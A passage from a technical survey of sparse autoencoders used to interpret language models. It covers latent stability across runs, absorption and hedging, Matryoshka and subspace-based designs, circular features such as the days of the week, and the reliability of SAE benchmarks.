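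By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, even though its partner latent in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

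The proportion of latents that SAEs had in common rose with longer training, fell as dictionaries grew, and was higher for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

### Evidence that some features are stable

The unstable latents may matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and most of the information the model uses for its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As groups, however, they reflected structure that recurred across runs. When a feature takes up several dimensions, SAEs from different runs can recover the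 same subspace but divide it into different directions. As with explained variance, though, a small average effect can hide a rare feature that matters for safety.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical units may exist after all. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds, that only a few features are present at a time, and that these occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, larger SAEs with a suitable L0 recover more of the features, starting with the most common. Small and large dictionaries would therefore differ because the small ones are incomplete, even though the underlying features are the same.

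They tested this theory on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while principal components mostly shared none.
- In three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and biological species), SAEs recovered both general and specific features best at the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and came back at larger ones.

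The last result conflicts with the usual view that splitting and absorption only get worse as dictionaries grow. It comes from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, whereas the first-letter experiments measured absorption in a model's activations on single tokens. General features might therefore not return in larger SAEs for chatbots. The matches also don't account for about 30% of the smaller dictionaries' features.

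### Training methods that reduce the flaws

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the loss. They arrange the latents in nested groups, such as the first 2,048, the first 6,144 and so on up to all 65,536. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖²

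ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the example above, suppose the first group has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If the general latent fires on "short", that group's squared error is 1, because only c is missing. If it does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption now increases the error, so the smaller groups tend to keep the general concepts, and later latents can specialise without stopping the general ones from firing.

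On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, and each first letter needed one latent instead of three. They were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. However, they explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

Matryoshka SAEs do not remove every flaw. *Feature Hedging* points out that hedging affects the smallest groups more, because they are in effect small SAEs. Absorption and hedging distort a general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so the paper gives the groups different weights to make the two flaws cancel. This improved several benchmark scores and worsened one. The paper also shows that no single weight is right for every latent.

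Nested groups also do not ensure that two training runs find the same latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to extract a reusable core of latents. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they ranked the latents in its smallest group by estimated effect on the model's predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They then trained a new SAE with this set's encoder directions frozen and everything else trained from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around this core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark measures. However, the core is small compared with the dictionary's 65,000 latents, and its persistence is not evidence that independent runs would find it, because each round copies encoder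 directions from the one before.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) addressed the disagreement between runs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They proved that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and equally good reconstructions but still activate different latents on the same input. They then modified a TopK SAE by allowing latents to have negative values, penalizing overlap between the directions of latents that fire together, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table gives the average overlap between the latents that two separately trained SAEs activate on the same input, where 1 means complete agreement.

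| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| With negative values and the overlap penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| With all three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 |

All three changes together almost eliminated the disagreement on artificial data but slightly increased it on the real model, even though the combined version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the training process, not the design. Allowing negative values increased agreement between runs the most on Pythia-160M, but greater agreement did not make the latents better at detecting known concepts. Detection accuracy stayed at about 0.91 for all four versions.

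### Which uses the flaws damage

Absorption lowers recall, so an inactive latent is weak evidence that its concept is absent. A monitor that relies on a latent for "dangerous pathogens" might miss anthrax because anthrax has its own latent. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help if the general latent's value is exactly zero. The errors are also systematic, since the missed cases are the ones distinctive enough to have their own latents.

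Absorption harms editing less. It changes the general latent's encoder, but in the worked example the latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so adding that direction strengthens "starts with S" and nothing else. Removing the concept is harder. On "short", the general latent is already at zero, so switching it off has no effect, and switching off the latent for "short" removes the whole word, not just its first letter. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gives by switching off the old letter's latent and switching on a new one. In the best layers this often worked, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others.

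Splitting leaves a broad concept without a single latent that covers it, and each narrow latent recalls only some of the cases. Methods that use groups of latents can largely make up for this. A classifier for words starting with L had an F1 score about 0.08 higher with two latents than with one, because it could combine the capital and lower-case versions. Grouping is less effective against absorption, because the missing cases may be scattered over hundreds of latents and a label such as "short" doesn't indicate that the latent also carries information about the letter S.

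Hedging and a badly chosen L0 mainly damage the precision and causal effect of latents. If a latent for medical advice contains some of the direction for politeness, polite text raises its activation, and strengthening it also makes the model more polite. Using more latents does not help if they are all mixed in this way.

The latents an SAE learns depend on its random seed and dictionary size. This instability matters most for claims about the units of a model, such as how many features it has or which three features it combines to reach an answer, because a different SAE might support a different claim equally well. Like reconstruction error, instability does little harm when researchers use a latent only as a lead and then confirm the finding without the SAE. But they learn little from failing to find a concept in one dictionary, because another SAE's dictionary might contain it.

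## Features that are not single directions

Some features in a model are not single directions. No latent can match all of such a feature, because each latent adds only one direction to the reconstruction. Splitting and absorption, by contrast, can occur even when every feature is a single direction.

### Dimensions, curves and magnitudes

Some features take several numbers to describe. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) gives a test for whether such a feature is made up of simpler ones. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, if a model stores latitude and longitude and the two vary independently, it has two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds are also reducible if each breed has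 its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

The values of a concept may also lie on a curved line or surface, which researchers call a manifold. Hues, for instance, form a circle. The angle alone gives a position on the circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions. Circles still fit a looser form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the whole feature lies in the plane spanned by two fixed directions and the model can add it to other features as usual.

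Non-linear encodings depart further from the hypothesis because no fixed set of directions isolates the information. For example, a network might store several items along the same direction and distinguish them by magnitude.

### The days of the week as a circle

Suppose a model places the days of the week at equal angles on a circle, with Monday as day 0:

day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

| Day | k | Position |
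|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.62, −0.78) |

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, no single direction preserves their order. Measuring along Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, 0.62. Tilting the direction by 10° towards Tuesday gives seven different values, but from highest to lowest they run Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

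An SAE can nevertheless reconstruct all seven points perfectly with one latent per day. Let latent k compute

zₖ = ReLU(2.66 × (measurement along day k) − 1.66)

On a latent's own day, the measurement and the latent's value are both 1. On the two neighbouring days, the measurement is 0.62, which gives −0.01 before the ReLU and zero after it. The other days give even lower values before the ReLU, so they also give zero after it. If each latent's decoder direction is its own day's position, the error is always zero. Covering a feature piece by piece in this way is called tiling.

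Four latents could also represent the seven days, with one pointing each way along each of the two axes. But two of them would have to fire on every day except Monday, and the sparsity penalty would average 1.27, compared with 1 for the seven latents. Training therefore favours the seven latents, for the same reason it favours splitting in general.

Tiling hides what the days have in common. "One day later" is a rotation of the circle by 51.4°, and adding a fixed vector can't produce this effect for every day. Adding the vector seven times would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, so the vector would have to be zero. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so the edit moves Friday back a day instead of forward.

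### How researchers found and tested the circles

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for multi-dimensional features. They grouped decoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from the latents of one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Statistical tests of irreducibility ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

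To test whether models use the circles for weekdays and months, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as swapping the entire activation did.

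The experimenters intervened on a circle found by a probe trained on labelled days. They had trained both the probe and the SAE at layer 8 of Mistral. A plane taken from the SAE's latents worked somewhat less well than the probe's circle at that layer, but it transferred much better to layer 6. A group of latents can thus recover a feature that no single latent represents.

The interventions show that the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about, but not that it computes the answer by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds ordinary numbers and converts the sum back into a day or month.

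### How SAEs represent manifolds in practice

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tiling with what it calls capture. An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of latents fires at every point on it and their activation strengths give the point's position. About three latents should be enough for a manifold that occupies three dimensions.

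The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained share kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds compactly. Individual latents were selective for single weekdays. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Many latents also overlapped, so the tiling was less tidy than in the seven-latent example.

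The way SAEs tile a feature can vary most between runs when the feature is continuous. A circle of hues has no natural boundaries between tiles, whereas the seven days of the week are already separate, which leaves much less room for variation.

Tiling also makes it hard to see which latents belong together. In the worked example, the decoder directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. A search that links similar directions can still connect the whole week through neighbouring days, which may be why Engels and colleagues' method found it. But when Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for days, colours and temperatures, cosine similarity did not sort them into the right groups.

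Statistics about when latents fire worked better. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates whether one latent's firing makes another's more or less likely after accounting for all the other latents. Latents that tile the same manifold tend not to fire together, so they have strong negative links. Without using labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the statistics.

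### Information stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a clear case of non-linear encoding (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest networks represented each token with the same direction wherever it appeared and encoded its position in the magnitude along that direction.

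In simplified form, the state after reading the tokens A, B, C is

h = 1·a + 0.1·b + 0.01·c

where a, b and c are the tokens' directions. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and repeats the process. The researchers call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

They tested this account by trying to replace one token in the stored sequence. The table shows how often the edit worked when they assumed each position has its own set of directions, and when they assumed position depends on scale.

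| Size of the network's state | Separate directions | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks have a separate direction for each position. The edits based on scale also work on them, probably because such edits can reproduce the way these networks store tokens. Edits based on the assumption that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own direction also work on some medium-sized networks.

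An SAE would handle an onion representation badly. Suppose it has latents for three orthogonal directions, a, b and c. The same latents fire for "A, B, C" as for "C, B, A", so anyone who checks only which latents are active cannot recover the order. The SAE may also drop the smallest term, 0.01·c. Representing it reduces the squared error by at most 0.0001, and if the L1 penalty weight λ is above 0.02, leaving the latent at zero gives a lower loss.

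It is uncertain whether onion representations matter for language models. They suit sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order, and in these experiments only the smallest networks learned no other solution. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the design behind today's language models. They suggest that large models might still use similar encodings, because these models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions. That is a reason to search for such encodings, but it does not show that they are common.

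### SAEs built from subspaces

If a feature occupies several dimensions, an SAE could give it a group of directions that switch on together. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first show why ordinary SAEs need so many latents. Suppose a feature varies continuously in d dimensions and only k latents may fire for it, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of latents has to grow at least in proportion to

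(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

When one latent is active, halving the reconstruction error requires about twice as many latents for a two-dimensional feature and about 32 times as many for a six-dimensional one. An L1 penalty can provably favour extra directions even when the dictionary already contains enough to rebuild the feature exactly. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

Their alternative, SASA, measures how strongly each group responds overall and keeps only the strongest groups. Coordinates within an active group have no sparsity penalty, but a separate penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions. For GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions.

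| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automatic interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The gain in identifying members matters most here because it shows that a group for weekdays also carries information about which weekday it is. Ordinary SAEs could use up to six latents for the same task, so they had as many directions available. In Mistral 7B, one SASA group contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

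The interpretability score may be lower because one group can cover several concepts. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which are hard to summarise in a single label. Reducing the size of the groups from six directions to two raised average absorption in concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%.

A related design, the block-sparse featurizer, comes from work on images. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) separates which concepts are present from where each one lies on its manifold. Sparsity applies only to the first, so a whole circle of colours can switch on as one unit (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026).

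### How common are such features?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. They varied one concept at a time in fixed sentence templates and found curved shapes for age, temperature, colour, dates and other concepts. But they chose concepts whose values vary smoothly, so the result is weak evidence about concepts like "legal advice" or "Arabic script". Engels and colleagues searched more broadly and found few interpretable examples besides the calendar circles. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method.

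Peng and colleagues develop a theory in which all features are single directions. They prove that if such a set of features exists and occurs in varied enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. But the theorem assumes one-dimensional features, so it cannot show that models have them. Their finding that many latents recur in larger SAEs doesn't show this either, because a latent for Monday could recur in every dictionary whether or not the model represents the days of the week as points on a circle.

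Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days stand for times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

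They then moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a direction that did track the time of day changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations between them on the circle either. As a prompt became less certain, the activation moved from one day's position towards the centre, not around the edge towards the other day.

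The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day captures the right values and loses only their order. Weekdays are naturally discrete, though, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. There is good evidence that some features are multi-dimensional, but their share of all features in a large model is unknown.

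### Which uses tiling damages

Tiling does little harm if the aim is to detect a topic. A monitor for mentions of days of the week can raise an alarm when any of the seven latents fires. Its developers have to find all seven, because without the latent for Sunday the monitor would miss every mention of Sunday, but they don't need to know how the days are arranged.

Splitting the circle of weekdays into separate day latents is a bigger problem for explaining arithmetic on the days. An explanation based on these latents might list 49 separate rules, such as "Monday plus two gives Wednesday", even if the model uses one general procedure. As the addition in Llama shows, an explanation has to identify the computation that uses the feature as well as the feature's circular structure.

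Steering is difficult when the target is a position along a manifold. In the worked example, the halfway point on a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from all the days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along such straight lines with steering along a curve fitted through the days in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order, but along the straight line they jumped between days that are not neighbours. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly found that straight-line steering failed in artificial data once the curvature was high enough.

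Both paths in the weekday experiment end at the same point, so following the curve helps only at the intermediate steps. This matters more for a partial change, such as making a described person slightly older, than for replacing Monday with Thursday. The advantage also depends on the layer. Gupta and colleagues found that moving along the curve changed the output smoothly when they edited a layer near the end of the model, but in abrupt steps when they edited an early layer.

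A latent's effect on the output can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed individual latents of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and rarely found one consistent direction of change in the output. Even for latents linked to stable facts, such as the country a city is in, structured effects usually spanned several directions. Later layers could cause this variation by themselves, so it does not prove that the features are multi-dimensional.

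Tiling can also make related latents look unrelated. The latents for Monday and Thursday never fire on the same day of the week, and their decoder directions are almost opposite, but both latents belong to the same circle. An auditor who examined them separately might count two independent features and miss the circle.

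## What good benchmark scores do and do not show

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has found them. Instead, they use benchmark scores to choose between SAEs and to argue that a new design is better. Some of these scores stay high when parts of the SAE are random, or even when the language model has learned nothing.

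### What the scores measure

Besides explained variance and loss recovered, three kinds of score are common.

Automated interpretability methods score labels much as described earlier, but the language model now usually predicts only whether a latent fires on each new text, not how strongly. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can detect a concept that people have labelled, such as positive sentiment. The experimenter picks the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on them. The strictest version uses a single latent.

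RAVEL tests causal editing. For example, the experimenter tries to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. To do this, the experimenter copies some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", using a trained mask to select which ones. The score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended attribute ("cause") and one for leaving the others alone ("isolation").

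Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined these tests with a measure of reconstruction and four others:

- **Absorption** extends the first-letter test described earlier.
- **Unlearning** measures whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. The experimenter switches off the latents for gender and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions.
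- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses one classifier for each of several classes. Switching off the latents for one class should harm only that class's classifier.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that good reconstruction did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight tests. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability but worsened absorption. No L0 was best for every test, but values between 50 and 150 were a reasonable compromise. They advise against merging the results into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the merged score would hide these trade-offs.

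### Recovering known features

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs were set to match the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

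In the second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. In this test, mentioned earlier, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but found mainly the most common features. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

The test is unusually hard in one respect, because the artificial features interfere with one another more than they would in a space as large as Gemma 2 2B's. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304. But TopK's near-perfect result in the first version shows that an SAE could have recovered the features. The test is otherwise easy, because the features occur independently and the SAEs have the right size and L0.

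*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger artificial test in which features are correlated and form hierarchies. *Sanity Checks* ran its four designs on this test with an L0 of 20, and TopK again did best. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, while explained variance ranged from 77 to 90%.

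Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat such tests as a minimum standard. An SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence that an SAE will work, since real models also have features that are not single directions, such as the weekday circle.

### SAEs with random parts

For real models, *Sanity Checks* compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted:

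- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, but the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the best restricted version scored about as well as the ordinary SAE: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. If these scores measured whether an SAE has learned a model's features, ordinary SAEs should have done much better than all three restricted versions.

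These figures are from whichever restricted version did best on each test. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
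| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on every test. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons might have missed real differences.

The restricted SAEs also learn a lot. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can do well on both by learning a useful encoder. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for these two tests, and it does worse. It still beats guessing, which scores 0.5, partly because a few of its 73,728 random latents are likely to correlate with any given concept by chance.

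The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37°, so a decoder direction can become

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so the latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. *Sanity Checks* calculates that a random start has essentially no chance of being close enough to a given feature for an exact match. That is correct, but a partial match may be enough to edit the model's answers.

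The paper's results suggest that the directions' freedom to move matters. The editing score fell from 0.73 with a similarity limit of 0.8 to 0.71 with a limit of 0.9, 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, and 0.56 when equally random directions could not move at all.

Editing scores are also easy to misread because the lowest realistic score is about 0.5. An edit that changes nothing gets no credit for cause but full credit for isolation. At a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the ordinary ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance but scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its ordinary counterpart. Scores this close to 0.5 show that the test barely worked at these layers, so the small gaps between SAEs are not evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

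The comparison shows that high scores are weak evidence that each latent matches a feature, since SAEs that cannot match most features exactly get similar scores. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing, and *Sanity Checks* presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. The paper recommends training all three restricted versions alongside any new design and comparing them separately on each test.

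### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers. They also used copies of the models saved before training. They then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations and had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE.

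In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

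A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers preserve some of the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn latents for individual words. One latent from an untrained model fired on the word "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, student essays and vehicle documents. Such a latent is easy to label, and the label predicts its activity well, but it describes the input text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

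To detect this difference, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has zero entropy, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents fired on many tokens but still had accurate labels. In random models, entropy was generally lower, and latents did not become more abstract in later layers.

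An SAE can therefore get high interpretability scores without having found anything the model learned. The scores are still informative about single latents, since a label that predicts a latent's activity is useful to someone who wants to know when it fires.

### How reliable the tests are

A benchmark also has to give consistent results and rank better SAEs higher. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped to develop SAEBench, examined six of its tests.

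The first check was to run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the results, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
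| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a gap of 0.03 on the original probing test, like the one in *Sanity Checks*, is too small to interpret from one run of each SAE. A newer version of the test with 113 datasets is much more precise.

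For the second check, Chanin followed the scores as SAEs trained. SCR and TPP scores calculated by switching off 500 latents fell during training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. On only 7 of 34 scores were the differences between the four variants clearly larger than the random variation between and during training runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of the 113-dataset probing test. On several of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

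The third check used 35 SAEs trained on artificial data, where Chanin could compare test scores with how well the decoder directions matched the true features. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with this true quality, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the easiest version of sparse probing, so that version could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. TPP's correlation with true quality was close to zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, an ideal SAE made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

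Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. This removes part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, but they also did best in SAEBench on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The interpretability and RAVEL tests require real language, so Chanin could not compare either with known features, and both tests could be precise but measure the wrong thing.

### Why average interpretability can mislead

Interpretability scores usually average over a random sample of latents and give each latent equal weight. But some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and others on fewer than one in a million. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that equal weighting can make an SAE look far more interpretable than it is in practice.

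Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 each fire on one token in 10,000 and have an interpretability score of 0.9. The other 100 fire on half of all tokens and have a score of 0.1. The ordinary average is

(9,900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.89

On a typical token, however, about 50 of the uninterpretable latents are active, along with only one of the others. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives

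(9,900 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (9,900 × 0.0001 + 100 × 0.5) = 0.12

A person who found nearly every feature clear when browsing the dictionary at random would still understand almost nothing when trying to explain the model's activation on a particular token.

Smith and colleagues compared both averages on SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary average showed no clear pattern. The weighted average interpretability generally fell as L0 rose, and latents that fired more often were less interpretable on average. A new penalty on frequent firing removed most of the high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the penalty might only split an uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often. Some frequent latents may also represent something meaningful that nobody has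 yet understood.

Frequency does not take account of how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, therefore measured each latent's share of the total activation:

share of latent i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently firing latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest average shares were less interpretable than others and more likely to have near-duplicates in the dictionary.

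A weighted average suits someone who wants to explain whole activations, but like explained variance, it gives almost no weight to anything rare, such as a latent for nerve agents. A safety team that plans to use only that latent should test it directly, because the weighted and unweighted averages are both largely irrelevant to that use.

### From a score to a guarantee

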